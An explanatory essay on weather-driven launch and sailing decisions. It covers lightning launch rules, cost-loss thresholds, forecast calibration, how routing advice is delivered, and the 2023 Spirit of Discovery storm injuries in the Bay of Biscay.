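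Accounts differ on whether the launch broke the rules that did apply. John Busse, the head of the inquiry, at first thought it had not. The rules barred liftoff with lightning within five miles of the pad, and the Los Angeles Times' *Four Lightning Bolts Linked to Electrical Failure on Rocket* quotes him as saying that a strike 16 minutes before launch was 17.8 miles away. UPI (1987) also called the weather technically acceptable. But other rules banned flight through a thunderstorm, or through cloud more than 5,000 feet thick if any part of it reached freezing. Data from passing aircraft suggested that the flight path was reasonably clear of thunderstorms, but other data suggested otherwise. The Space Review describes a habit at the time of collecting data until a good answer turned up and then stopping. NASA's formal investigation found "no convincing evidence" that the launch crew had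 met the criterion on electrical hazards, according to the Cape's own history, *The Cape, Chapter 3, Section 6*.

Busse's early view and the final finding are compatible because they assume different burdens of proof. The launch was probably allowed if a rocket may go unless somebody shows a violation, but it was not allowed if the rocket must stay until somebody shows compliance.

Nobody demonstrated either. The Air Force meteorologist finally told the launch team, "I'm go if you are." His job was to report whether the weather met the limits, and he had no vote on launching. The Space Review interprets his remark as "I don't know", which seems right, but the launch team took it as a yes. The investigators recommended that NASA's directives specify the duties of weather officers and launch directors.

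### The ten rules

NASA (2023) publishes the current lightning rules as a technical standard, and the Space Force and the FAA also use them. The rules put the burden of proof on the launch operator, who may not launch without clear and convincing evidence that the weather violates none of them. If it is unclear which rule covers a cloud, the operator must follow every rule that might apply. The standard also forbids switching off an instrument to create the appearance of compliance.

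The table simplifies the rules. Distances are in nautical miles, and most rules have exceptions for weak electric fields, faint radar echoes or similar evidence that a cloud is harmless.

| Rule | The rocket may not launch |
|---|---|
| Lightning | Within 30 minutes of lightning 10 miles or less from the flight path |
| Surface electric fields | Within 15 minutes of a ground reading of 1,000 volts per metre or more, within 5 miles of the path |
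| Cumulus clouds | Through a cloud whose top is at −5°C or colder, within 5 miles of one at −10°C, or within 10 miles of one at −20°C |
| Attached anvil clouds | Through or within 3 miles of the flat top spreading from a storm |
| Detached anvil clouds | Through a storm top that has broken away, until 3 hours after it detached and 4 hours after its last lightning |
| Debris clouds | Through or within 3 miles of the remains of a storm, for 3 hours |
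| Disturbed weather | Through a cloud belonging to a front or similar system, if its tops are below freezing and there is moderate rain or melting ice within 5 miles |
| Thick cloud layers | Through a layer at least 4,500 feet thick with any part between 0 and −20°C |
| Smoke plumes | Through a cumulus cloud that grew from a fire, until an hour after it leaves the smoke |
| Triboelectrification (charging by friction with ice) | Through cloud at −10°C or colder while flying slower than 3,000 feet per second, unless the rocket can tolerate the charge |

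Temperature matters because charge builds up mainly where ice and liquid water mix, and a colder cloud top usually means a taller cloud with more of that mixture.

Each launch company adds its own limits, called user constraints, which vary by rocket. They commonly cover temperature, rain, and surface wind, which could topple the rocket or push it back into the pad. An assigned weather officer goes over them with the company long before launch day.

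### Who stops the countdown

Descriptions of who decides at the Cape seem to contradict each other. In the September 2020 issue of Meteorological Technology International, Melody Lovin, a launch weather officer in the 45th Weather Squadron, said, "We give the go or no-go decision". She said a launch could be stopped until about five seconds before lift-off. But the Washington Examiner's *The space weather experts who give the go-ahead on when to launch* states that the customer makes the final decision after evaluating the squadron's information.

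Both are correct, but they apply to different situations. The launch company may not launch if the officer reports that the weather violates a lightning rule, or is unsure whether it does. Officers must be "clear and convinced" that no lightning rule is violated before they give a go, according to the *Launch Forecast FAQs* of Space Launch Delta 45, the Space Force unit to which the squadron belongs. Spaceflight Now's *Weather causes Atlas 5 countdown hold* (2017) reported that an officer stopped an Atlas 5 countdown with 97 seconds left in October 2017. When no rule forbids the launch, the company decides, and it need not launch just because the officer gives a go.

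The squadron and the company share responsibility for the user constraints. The company wrote the wind and rain limits, and officers call out violations during the countdown. For a few other constraints, such as wind shear at high altitude, the squadron may only supply data, and the company judges the result.

A weather officer can therefore veto a launch, but only under a rule, whereas an American airline dispatcher can refuse to release any flight they believe is unsafe. If the weather team sees a lightning hazard that the ten rules miss, it reports the danger to whoever holds final approval for the launch. That person must decide whether the hazard is real and, if it is, must not launch. The shuttle programme had a similar provision called the "Good Sense Rule".

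The company can also change the rules that apply to its launch, but it must do so early, because a launch director can't do so with four minutes left. It can propose an alternative rule if it shows convincingly that the alternative is at least as safe. For commercial launches, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Lightning hazard mitigation* also lets an operator use a vehicle designed to protect its safety-critical systems from a strike.

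### Limits that are too strict

Besides causing delays, strict limits can encourage waivers. A National Academies panel that reported after the 1987 loss found in *Sensitivity of the Space Program to Weather Elements* that launch directors had issued an average of two waivers of launch criteria for every shuttle flight. The panel worried that the new, more cautious rules would block so many launches that directors would have to waive them. Once waivers are routine, people are back to arguing on the day, and the written limit only makes the result look respectable.

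The better remedy is to revise the limits between launches. Roeder and McNamara describe several revisions. The squadron had occasionally seen electric fields rise just after sunrise with no significant clouds in the area, and in early summer 1996 this threatened to scrub a shuttle launch. NASA sent up instruments on balloons and found the effect too shallow to matter, so an exception was added to the rule. In 2003 measurements from aircraft showed dangerous fields in cloud too thin for the existing definition of a cloud's edge, so the definition became stricter. Two years later the same research led to a looser rule on anvil clouds, which the squadron expected to increase launch opportunities by 30 percent on days with such clouds.

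No launch in the United States has encountered or triggered lightning since 1987, according to NASA. This is good evidence that the rules are strict enough, but it can't show whether they are stricter than necessary, because nobody knows what would have happened if the grounded rockets had launched.

### The probability of violation

The ten rules govern the launch decision in the last minutes. A day earlier, the company has to decide whether to attempt the launch at all. To inform that decision, the squadron issues a "probability of violation", the chance that the weather will break a lightning rule or one of the included user constraints during the launch window. Dicht explains in *Inside the 45th Weather Squadron's Critical Role in Space Launches* that the forecasters take a baseline from historical climate data and compare it with the conditions they expect. Companies use the forecast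 to decide whether to postpone or begin fuelling, after which a delay becomes more expensive.

A 30 percent probability of violation does not mean a 70 percent chance of launching, although people easily read it that way. The forecast leaves out high-altitude wind shear, solar activity and the conditions for recovering boosters or crew at sea, any of which can stop a launch even when the weather at the launch site is good. It also leaves out technical faults, such as faulty valves.

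If the weather violates a rule, the officer stops the count and the rocket stays where it is. A 30 percent chance of a violation is therefore mostly the chance of a wasted day, not of an accident, so a company can reasonably attempt a launch at a probability that would be alarming if it referred to lightning strikes.

One limit in the shuttle criteria was a probability. Fuelling could not begin if forecasters saw more than a 20 percent chance of lightning within 5 nautical miles of the pad during the first hour. The launch director could make an exception, but only after consulting the weather officer and getting the safety director's agreement. The published criteria don't include a reason for choosing 20 percent rather than 10 or 40, though there is a standard way to work out such a number.

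### When a precaution pays

Suppose an operator can take a precaution, such as waiting a day, that costs C. Bad weather has probability p and causes a loss L unless the operator has taken the precaution.

With the precaution, the operator pays C whatever happens. Without it, the operator pays L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages out at p × L. The precaution is cheaper on average when

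p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

The fraction C/L, called the cost-loss ratio, is the probability above which the precaution is worth taking. If C is larger than L, the precaution is never worth taking, because it costs more than the damage.

The Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström made a similar argument in the 1920s. J. C. Thompson applied the rule to everyday forecasting in *On the Operational Deficiencies in Categorical Weather Forecasts* (1952), and he and Glenn Brier developed it in *The Economic Utility of Weather Forecasts* (1955).

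Here is an example with invented numbers. A grain ship has a flexible delivery date, so a day's delay costs its operator 50,000. Sailing into a storm would do 2,000,000 of damage that waiting would avoid. Its threshold is 50,000/2,000,000, or 2.5 percent. A heavy-lift ship in the same port would suffer the same damage, but its customer has hired cranes and crews to meet it, so a day's delay costs 400,000. Its threshold is 400,000/2,000,000, or 20 percent.

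The forecaster gives both ships a 5 percent chance of the storm, so the expected loss from sailing is 5 percent of 2,000,000, or 100,000. Waiting would cost the grain ship 50,000 and the heavy-lift ship 400,000. The grain ship should therefore stay and the heavy-lift ship should sail, and both captains have read the forecast correctly. The heavy-lift captain's decision is a good one on the information available, even if the storm comes and makes the captain look foolish.

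The rule also explains why a company might sensibly fuel a rocket when there is a 60 percent probability that the weather will violate the limits. Suppose, again with invented figures, that losing a day costs 300,000 and that fuelling for a failed attempt wastes another 100,000. Postponing now costs 300,000 for certain, while trying and failing costs 400,000. Postponing is therefore cheaper on average only when the probability of violation is above 75 percent.

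The threshold for lightning is very low. Roeder and McNamara put the cost of a scrub at between $150,000 and over $1 million, and the 1987 launch lost $161 million of hardware. Even at $1 million a scrub, the ratio of cost to loss is about 0.6 percent. This is a rough figure because the amounts come from different years and lightning does not always destroy a rocket. Apollo 12 and a Russian Soyuz in May 2019 both survived strikes, according to AccuWeather's *How the weather almost spelled disaster for Apollo 12*. If one strike in three destroyed the rocket, the threshold for a strike would still be under 2 percent. No forecaster can reliably tell a 1 percent chance of triggered lightning from a 3 percent chance by looking at a cloud, which is a good argument for a fixed rule with a wide margin.

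### The adviser who only says "go"

If the forecaster instead tells both ships that they are good to go, without mentioning the 5 percent risk, the advice suits the heavy-lift ship but is wrong for the grain ship. The forecaster must have judged 5 percent acceptable, and that judgment depends on the cost of waiting and the cost of the damage. The forecaster has therefore chosen a C and an L for each operator, probably without noticing, and the operators can't object because they never see the figures.

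The forecaster's own interests can also affect the advice. Fear of blame for a missed storm has the same effect as a very low probability threshold, and keeps ships in port that ought to sail. An adviser whose contract depends on pleasing the owner may instead understate the risk.

Giving the probability avoids this, and so does agreeing on the threshold first. A "go" from a weather officer at the Cape is less objectionable than one from a forecaster in a port because the Cape's rules, which anyone can read, already set out the trade-off. An operator who prefers a one-word answer can get an honest one by telling the adviser beforehand, "Call me if the chance of gusts over 40 knots goes above 5 percent."

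*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, 2012) tests some advisers' worry that clients will misunderstand probabilities. Participants played the manager of a road company who decided each night whether to pay for salt or risk a much larger penalty if the roads froze. Some saw only a forecast low temperature, some also saw an estimate of its uncertainty, and some got advice on whether to salt. People with the uncertainty estimate were more likely than those with the plain forecast to salt when they should and hold back when they shouldn't, and they trusted the forecast more. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, people with plain forecasts became reluctant to act, but the uncertainty estimate reduced this reluctance.

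In a later experiment on the same task, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn gave all participants advice and varied how often it proved a false alarm. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change whether people followed the advice. Adding a probability improved their compliance and their decisions. This suggests giving commanders the probability along with the recommendation.

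These were laboratory games with modest stakes. Participants also played many rounds and saw the result of each, whereas a master may face a serious storm decision only once or twice a year, and while tired. I expect the benefit to be smaller at sea, but I see no obvious reason for it to reverse.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The cost-loss rule works only if the forecaster's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten. Checking this requires collecting every occasion on which the forecaster gave 10 percent and counting how often the event happened.

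Poor calibration matters when the forecast probability and the true probability fall on opposite sides of a ship's threshold. If the forecaster says 5 percent but storms follow 15 percent of such forecasts, neither ship in the example is worse off, because both figures are above the grain ship's threshold of 2.5 percent and below the heavy-lift ship's 20 percent. But if the forecaster says 10 percent and the true figure is 30, the heavy-lift ship sails with an expected loss of 600,000 when it could have waited for 400,000. If the forecaster says 5 percent and the true figure is 1, the grain ship waits and spends 50,000 to avoid an expected loss of 20,000.

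Caution can also be counted twice. A forecaster who believes the chance of a storm is 2 percent might say 4 "to be safe". The grain ship's threshold already allows for how bad a storm would be, so the extra 2 points only delay the ship unnecessarily. The forecaster should give an honest estimate.

Forecasters can be very well calibrated when they get regular feedback. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler showed in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) that when American forecasters gave a chance of rain, it rained about that often. Forecasts of rare events are much harder to check. If forecasters gave a 2.5 percent chance of a storm 200 times, there should be about five storms. If the true chance were 1 percent, there would be about two, and random variation could easily hide the difference. Eisenhower's practice forecasts, made every Monday,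 would have taken nearly four years to reach 200.

Good calibration is not enough either. A forecaster who repeated the climatologists' D-Day figure of 1 in 13 every June would be well calibrated over the decades but would not help anyone choose a day.

### Where the simple rule fails

The rule requires the loss to be in money, so to apply it to a storm that could kill people, an operator has to put a value on each life. With 20 people aboard, an invented value of 10 million each, and a delay that costs 50,000, the threshold for a storm that would kill everyone is 0.025 percent, or 1 in 4,000. Nobody can calibrate a forecast that finely. Weighing lives against money this way is also morally difficult, because the people who would die are usually not the ones who save the 50,000. Regulators often cap the risk instead. Under eCFR's *Safety Requirements* for commercial launches, an operator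 may launch only if the risks to the public meet set criteria, including one for the expected number of casualties, even if a delay would be expensive.

Judging each departure separately hides the risk that builds up over many. At a 2 percent chance of the storm, the grain ship should sail, since the expected loss of 40,000 is less than the 50,000 cost of waiting. Over a hundred such departures, though, the chance of at least one 2,000,000 loss is about 87 percent. A large company can absorb that loss and still expect to save money, because a hundred delays would cost 5,000,000 against an expected 4,000,000 in damage. A company with one ship and no reserves may go bankrupt at the first storm. Its L should include the loss of the business, so its threshold for waiting should be lower.

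Operators also have more choices than going now or waiting a day. Suppose the grain ship could wait six hours for 20,000, which would cut the chance of the storm from 5 percent to 1.5, or wait a day for 50,000, which would cut it to 0.5. The expected total cost, counting both damage and waiting, is 100,000 for sailing now, 50,000 for the six-hour wait and 60,000 for the full day. A captain who compared only sailing now with waiting a day would choose the full day, at an expected cost 10,000 higher than that of the six-hour wait. The weather can also be worse after a delay. If Eisenhower had waited for the next suitable tides, he would have met a gale.

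Waiting for a better forecast is often the most useful choice. Suppose the chance is 5 percent now, but a new forecast in two hours will revise it to either 1 percent (five times in six) or 25 percent (one time in six), for an average of 5 percent. Waiting two hours costs 5,000. If the new figure is 1 percent, the grain ship sails with an expected loss of 20,000. If it is 25 percent, the ship delays at a cost of 50,000. This plan costs 30,000 on average, including the wait, compared with 50,000 for delaying immediately and 100,000 for sailing immediately. The simple rule would delay the ship immediately because it doesn't account for forecasts that have not arrived yet.

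According to The Space Review, a launch team at Vandenberg faced this choice in November 1985 as it prepared to launch a weather satellite on an Atlas E. A balloon three hours before launch had found acceptable winds at altitude, and the team would normally have skipped the final, optional balloon. But the Air Force meteorologist told the test director that the winds would change radically over the next hour or so. The test director ordered the balloon, despite loud protests that they had enough data to go. Fifteen minutes before the scheduled launch, he learned that the winds exceeded what the rocket could withstand by 18 percent.

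## Getting the advice to the person who decides

The meteorologist at Vandenberg could tell the test director about the wind and hear his answer, but a weather routing service often has to email its warning without knowing whether the right person will read it. On 3 November 2023 two services advised against taking the cruise ship Spirit of Discovery across the Bay of Biscay. One sent its warning to email accounts that nobody was checking, and it is unclear whether the other's warning reached the captain. The ship entered the bay the next morning. In the storm 115 passengers suffered injuries, and one of them died.

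### What the advice should contain

The closest thing to an international rule on the subject is *Participation of Ships in Weather Routeing Services* (2002), a circular from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. It followed a reopened inquiry into the loss of the Derbyshire, an ore carrier that sank off Okinawa in a typhoon in 1980. Her master had routing advice, but the court concluded it did not tell him enough to avoid the worst of the storm. The circular is only guidance. IMO described routing services as "relatively unregulated" and asked governments to encourage owners and masters to write its minimum standards into their contracts.

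Under those standards, the master should get weather information for the proposed route, before sailing if possible. The information should include wave height and, if possible, swell direction. The service should also give the level of accuracy, the probability that the weather pattern will change and, where it can, the source of its data. Any advice should take full account of the ship's speed and handling.

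The message also needs to tell the master when it was issued and when the observations behind the forecast were made, because a message sent at noon may be based on data from the night before. The captain of the cargo ship El Faro, which sank in a hurricane in 2015, was relying partly on storm data that were many hours old.

The source of a forecast matters because a master who has two forecasts may not have two independent opinions. If both services start from the same computer model, their agreement adds little evidence that the forecast is right.

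The service should also state the route and speed it has assumed. Ushant, off Brittany, is about 390 nautical miles from Cape Finisterre, in northwest Spain. A ship making 16 knots is halfway across in about 12 hours, while one making 12 knots takes about 16. Those four hours matter a good deal in a building storm. On the day of the accident, the waves grew by almost two metres between noon and four o'clock.

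Wave heights also need a definition. Forecasters usually give the "significant" height, which is the average of the highest third of the waves, and the largest single wave can be twice as high. A master who takes "7 metres" to mean the largest wave could meet one of 14 metres.

The case for including probabilities is strong. A Met Office review of 25 years of research supports it, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* (2026). Unlikely extremes belong in the forecast too. Seven people died when the superyacht Bayesian sank off Sicily in August 2024, after winds of about 80 miles an hour knocked it onto its side in less than 15 seconds. British investigators found that no forecast had explicitly predicted such winds, according to Hindustan Times' *Superyacht that sank off Sicily was 'vulnerable' to high winds*. They made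 recommendations on how forecasts should represent rare but severe weather.

An adviser should then say what would change the forecast. A master who is told, "If the low is south of 47° north by six this evening, expect 10 metres instead of 7," knows what to check at six and why.

Finally, the service should state its forecast, such as "expect 10-metre waves from noon", separately from its judgement about what the ship should do, such as "we recommend waiting off Portugal". A recommendation alone, like a bare "go", leaves out the risk behind it. A master who gets only the forecast may not realise that a professional thinks he should not go. IMO's standards don't call for this separation.

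### A named reader and a reply

IMO also recommends that the master have clear instructions, before the ship sails, on how to reach the service. Advice should come at regular intervals, more often when conditions are changing quickly, and the master should be able to ask for more in between. Each piece of advice should require the master to reply with at least the ship's position, course and speed. The service should also encourage the master to report the weather at the ship's location and to name a preferred route.

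The ship's reply lets the weather service correct its forecast. If the service assumed 12 knots and the ship reports making 16, the service knows at once that it has forecast for the wrong stretch of water.

The standards do not cover what the service should do when nobody replies. A contract could name someone on the ship to read the advice and a deputy, set a time limit for the reply, and give a telephone number to call if the time runs out. The service could reserve these calls for advice against the ship's current plan, since no service can telephone every ship about every daily forecast, and masters would soon stop listening if it did.

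A reply also has to show that somebody understood the message. An automatic receipt shows only that somebody opened it, and a tired officer can type "Received" without reading to the end, so that reply mostly protects the service. A better reply repeats the important part and states what the ship will do: "Understand 10 to 13 metres tomorrow and your advice to wait. Continuing north until 20:00, then deciding." The service can then see whether the officer has misread the forecast.

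The company ashore should get a copy of the advice, since somebody there may see a problem that the captain has missed. But because the owner usually pays for the service, the company's office can easily become the main recipient. A warning sent only to the office reaches the captain only if someone there notices it and passes it on.

All of this has to happen again when the plan changes. Advice for a ship bound for northern Spain may not cover the sea beyond it. The crew should tell the service about the new plan, treat the old advice as void, and wait for the reply before committing the ship. While waiting, a ship already at sea can often continue along the part of the track that the old and new plans share, which is nearly as good as an airliner waiting at the gate.

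### The cancelled port call

Spirit of Discovery belonged to Saga Cruises, which markets its cruises to people over 50. The *Report on the investigation into the loss of propulsion in heavy weather* (2026), by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), gives the average age of her 943 passengers as 78.8. The oldest was 96. Saga set the itinerary, while a management company, V.Ships, ran the ship's technical operation and wrote her safety procedures. The ship left Portsmouth on 24 October 2023 for a two-week cruise to Madeira, the Canary Islands and A Coruña in northern Spain. The captain, who had served eight times as a relief captain, took the permanent post that day.

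The captain took the weather seriously from early on. On 29 October the captain raised concerns with Saga about the voyage home, and by 1 November they had agreed to cancel a stop at Las Palmas. They planned for the ship to reach A Coruña on the morning of the 4th, wait out the storm there and leave on the 5th. On the 2nd the crew worked through their heavy weather checklists.

At about 10:00 on 3 November, as the ship passed the southern tip of Portugal, the port agent emailed to say that A Coruña would be closed the next day. The forecast waves of 6 to 9 metres were above the harbour's limit for transferring a pilot, which was enough to decide the closure. The ship had no such limit for the open sea outside.

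The captain and Saga had already ruled out Vigo and El Ferrol because of the swell. The captain thought Porto offered too little protection. Lisbon had a sheltered berth, but the captain understood from Saga that port workers there planned to strike and that the ship might not be able to leave. The captain and Saga agreed that the ship should go straight to Portsmouth. The designated person ashore, who links a ship to its managers on safety matters, called to discuss and agree the new passage plan.

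The crew told the routing services about the change at about midday, and the chief officer put the new plan into effect at about 14:00, before either service had answered. Similarly, the Delta crew of 2004 asked their dispatcher about a new route and took off before his answer arrived. Spirit of Discovery, however, still had 18 hours before entering the Bay of Biscay and would be sailing along the coast of Portugal for much of the way.

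At 14:00 the captain also explained the plan to the passengers. The ship would keep the wind and sea behind her on the port side and pass ahead of the storm. One passenger, who had raised the same worry the day before, said this would endanger older people and suggested sheltering in Lisbon. The captain explained about the strike.

### Three services and two speeds

Saga paid for three weather services. BVS was onboard software that updated automatically, and the crew could set the route and speed themselves. Navimeteo and Weather Routing Incorporated (WRI) sent daily emails. The table gives their forecasts for the afternoon of 4 November, with wind on the Beaufort scale and significant wave heights.

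| Service | Assumed speed | Forecast on the morning of the 3rd | Forecast on the afternoon of the 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| BVS | About 16 knots | Force 7, 7 m | Force 8, 7 to 8 m |
| Navimeteo | About 12 knots | Force 9, 6.5 m | Force 10 to 11, 8 to 12 m |
| WRI | About 12 knots | No message | Force 10, 13 m |

The morning forecasts assumed that the ship would stop at A Coruña, so Navimeteo's forecast did not cover the bay. When the port call was cancelled, BVS was the only one of the three that the captain could adjust to the new plan immediately, and the captain understandably used it.

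By the afternoon the highest forecast was almost double the lowest. The assumed speeds probably explain part of the gap, because a slower ship would be further south when the storm arrived. The slower forecasts still mattered to a captain who planned on 16 knots, because the plan to outrun the weather worked only if the ship kept up her speed. The BVS forecast assumed she would, and the other two were closer to what she would meet if she slowed down. The three forecasts would have been more useful side by side, with their speeds marked, than any one of them alone.

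The captain also consulted three public weather websites, and the ship could receive NAVTEX, the official warnings that print out on the bridge. A warning issued at 10:30 on the 3rd gave wave heights of 4 to 9 metres off Finisterre and in the bay, possibly rising to between 6 and 14. That range is too wide to show whether to expect 7 metres or 13, but it should have worried anyone relying on 7 metres.

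### Two warnings

Navimeteo's reply to the change of plan began, "Heading towards Portsmouth is not a good idea." Navimeteo predicted storm-force winds and 12-metre waves until Sunday the 5th, and suggested sheltering south of Portugal and heading north only from Monday. It sent the email at 14:08 on a Friday to a group of Saga accounts that nobody was monitoring, and nobody forwarded it to the ship. MAIB could not explain why the email had not also gone to the captain or the designated person ashore.

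WRI messaged both the ship and Saga at 17:03. It said its advice was based on the master's intention to go direct to Portsmouth, and warned of "unavoidable dangerous and very heavy conditions" with swells of 10 to 13 metres. It recommended sheltering along the Portuguese coast, no further north than 40°N, until noon UTC on the 5th. This was good advice by almost any standard, since it covered the plan, the conditions, where to wait and when to leave. It also came early enough, as the ship was probably still three or four hours from 40°N.

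MAIB found no sign that the captain and officers discussed the advice, and could not tell whether anyone had brought it to the captain's attention. The captain did not formally reconsider the plan.

At about 18:00 Saga's head of safety and policy assurance emailed the captain and senior officers, advising that the doctor prepare for passenger injuries and suggesting a review of the mass-casualty plan. So at least one person ashore expected weather that could hurt people and could easily reach the ship, while Navimeteo's warning remained unread in the company's email accounts.

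Better delivery might not have changed the decision, because the captain had just explained the plan to the whole ship and had a forecast that supported it. WRI's message apparently reached the ship and had no visible effect. But a captain who had to answer two separate services, both advising shelter, would at least have had to give a reason for going on.

### The poster

The captain's reason would probably have drawn on a poster of diagrams that the shipyard, Meyer Werft, had supplied. The diagrams were based on tests with a scale model. An officer picked the one for the expected wave height, found the ship's speed and the direction of the waves, and read off whether the ship would lose speed, take water over the bow, roll more than 2 degrees or make people seasick.

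BVS gave a wave height of about 7 metres. The poster's diagram for the highest waves covered 7.5 metres, and it indicated that the ship would be fine at any speed above 9 knots with the waves behind her and the stabilisers working. The crossing looked comfortable at 16 knots.

One weakness was that the poster left little margin for forecast error. Its diagram was for 7.5-metre waves, so if the real waves were 8 percent higher than a 7-metre forecast, they already exceeded it. By the afternoon, even BVS gave a range that reached 8 metres. The diagram also provided no evidence about 10-metre waves. People can easily place too much trust in software and a printed chart that agree with each other, a risk related to automation bias.

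The second weakness, which was harder to see from the bridge, was that none of the diagrams covered the risk of the propellers coming out of the water. This had happened in February 2023, under a different captain, when the ship met 12-metre waves head-on in the Norwegian Sea and both propulsion units shut down. The manufacturer, Siemens Energy, replied in May that the shutdowns protected the motors and could happen again in heavy weather. MAIB thinks the crew probably didn't expect the same trouble with the waves behind them. It calls the captain's reliance on the poster "optimistic". That seems fair, but the poster was also the best guide to the ship's behaviour that anyone had given the captain.

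### In the Bay of Biscay

The ship rounded Cape Finisterre at about 08:00 on 4 November in a force 10 wind. By noon she was making about 16 knots, as planned, but pitching heavily and rolling violently.

MAIB later had the Met Office reconstruct the waves the ship met. The significant height was 8.1 metres at noon, 9.0 at 14:00, 10.0 at 16:00 and 10.7 at 18:00. The noon figure is the fairest test of the plan because the ship was still following it, and the waves already exceeded the poster's limit. By the later times, she had almost stopped and was no longer outrunning the weather.

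Shortly after 12:30 the port propeller almost certainly came out of the water. Without the water's resistance, its motor raced past its safety limit and the control system shut it down. A sensor had just detected a small amount of liquid inside the propeller unit, so the system also turned the unit sideways and locked the propeller. The starboard unit did the same at 12:36. The ship lost speed and swung almost broadside to the waves. The ship's stabilisers folded away automatically when the crew used the bow thrusters to steer, and the rolling got worse.

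The engineers had one unit running again within about ten minutes and the other by 13:08, but eight more shutdowns followed over the next 15 hours. The ship could not resume its passage until the following morning.

About two-thirds of the injured passengers who answered MAIB's survey were hurt when the propulsion first failed. Many were in the main restaurant, where light tables and chairs slid across the deck. Eight people went to hospital when the ship reached Portsmouth. One of them, Trevor Gilks, aged 85, died on 8 November. His chair had toppled backwards at about 17:10 on the 4th, and the medical team, which worked for 19 hours with one half-hour break, was slow to recognise his spinal injury. MAIB found that the delay led to treatment that may have affected how severe the injury became.

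Bad communication was only one cause. International rules require a ship's propulsion to keep working in rolls of up to 22.5 degrees and pitches of up to 7.5 degrees. Spirit of Discovery lost propulsion while rolling no more than 13 degrees and pitching about 4. With better machinery, she might have reached Portsmouth with only minor damage. Still, either service's advice would have kept her out of those waves.

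### Would waiting have helped?

MAIB modelled the same crossing with a later start.

| Delay | Significant wave height | Arrival at Portsmouth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 m | 6 November, 21:30 |
| 24 hours | 7.1 m | 6 November, 23:00 |
| 36 hours | 5.5 m | 7 November, 11:00 |
| 48 hours | 3.8 m | 7 November, 23:00 |

The model used the weather that occurred, so it can't show what the captain could have known on the 3rd. This matters less because both routing services had forecast that waiting would help.

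The ship reached Portsmouth about 12 hours ahead of schedule, despite the night she spent barely moving. MAIB concludes that the programme had room for a delay of up to 24 hours. But after a 24-hour delay the ship would still have met waves of 7.1 metres, well above the 4 metres that her own procedures defined as adverse weather. WRI's advice, allowing for the run from 40° north to Cape Finisterre, implied a delay of roughly 40 hours. That would have reduced the waves to around 5 metres but brought the ship into port some hours late, with the next cruise's passengers waiting. The captain had a choice between a late arrival and a rough crossing, but MAIB found that the captain and officers never formally considered it.

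Investigators found no indication that Saga had put commercial pressure on the captain to continue. The company had already agreed to drop Las Palmas, and the captain made the final decision on any change.

MAIB concluded that the crew and the staff ashore had no framework for challenging the plan because the ship's procedures set no limits on roll or pitch. The procedures defined adverse weather by wind and wave height. Some other cruise operators, by contrast, treat a roll of 5 degrees as a serious risk to passengers. If a rule had required a joint review above 7.5 metres, a shore manager with doubts could have requested one by forwarding WRI's email.

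Saga and V.Ships have since introduced weather limits for the ship and its sister ship. Meyer Werft has produced a new poster that covers propeller exposure in waves of up to 10.5 metres.

Saga accepts MAIB's recommendations but not all of its conclusions. In a statement quoted in Cruise.Blog's *Cruise passenger died from severe injury during storm at sea, report says* (2026), the company added that "the synopsis does not accurately reflect the report". Saga does not specify which conclusions it rejects. It may be objecting to the synopsis's claim that nobody effectively challenged the decision "despite weather guidance advising against the crossing", which seems to imply that everyone had read the guidance and went ahead anyway. The body of the report describes one warning that nobody read and another that the captain may never have seen. This version is fairer to the captain but hardly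 more favourable to Saga, because the warnings went to Saga's own accounts.

### A briefing record for the voyage

The ship's planning forms covered navigation but did not require anyone to predict how the waves would affect her. The record below is an illustration based on MAIB's findings. It shows what might have been written at 18:00 on 3 November, 14 hours before she entered the bay.

| Entry | Spirit of Discovery, 3 November 2023, 18:00 | What a reader would have noticed |
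|---|---|---|
| Plan | Direct to Portsmouth at about 16 knots, passing ahead of the storm. A Coruña cancelled this morning. | The crew adopted the plan before either routing service had replied. |
| Who decides | The captain. Contact ashore: the designated person. | Navimeteo's warning went to neither of them. |
| Time of issue | BVS forecast used for the plan: late morning. Navimeteo: 14:08. WRI: 17:03. | The plan rests on the oldest of the three. |
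| Sources | BVS, Navimeteo, WRI, NAVTEX. | All but BVS allow for waves of 12 metres or more. |
| Assumed speed | BVS: 16 knots. Navimeteo and WRI: 12 knots. | The forecasts are for different positions. Ask both services to repeat theirs at 16 knots. |
| Expected waves, afternoon of the 4th | BVS: 7 to 8 m. Navimeteo: 8 to 12 m. WRI: 13 m. | Every service's range goes above 7.5 metres. |
| Uncertainty | A spread of 7 to 13 m, unexplained. | Nobody has asked the services why they differ. |
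| Ship's limits | Poster ends at 7.5 m and omits propeller exposure. No limit on roll or pitch. | Nothing on board supports a crossing in higher waves. |
| What would change the plan | Blank. | Nobody has set a wave height or a minimum speed for turning back. |
| Recommendations | Navimeteo: shelter south of Portugal until Monday the 6th. WRI: stay south of 40° north until noon UTC on the 5th. | Both services advise against the plan. |
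| Read and acknowledged | Navimeteo: by nobody. WRI: not known. | Somebody needs to telephone the captain. |
| Alternatives | Vigo, El Ferrol, Porto and Lisbon rejected. Delay: not assessed. | Nobody has worked out what waiting would cost. |
| Decision and next review | Continue north. Time of next review: blank. | The ship will pass 40° north in two or three hours. |

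## Questioning the commander and resisting pressure to go

Giving the commander final authority settles whose decision stands after a disagreement, but it leaves open whether anyone else must speak up and how the commander must respond if they do.

Two accidents in the 1970s showed airlines the danger of crews not speaking up. In 1977 two Boeing 747s collided at Tenerife and 583 people died, partly because the copilot and flight engineer did not challenge their captain's decision to take off before he had confirmed that the runway was clear. The following year a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear fault. The other two crew members either didn't realize how little fuel was left or failed to make him understand. Airlines responded with training called crew resource management. The version for ships is bridge resource management,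 which the NTSB's *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017) describes as teaching junior officers to challenge their seniors and seniors to welcome those challenges.

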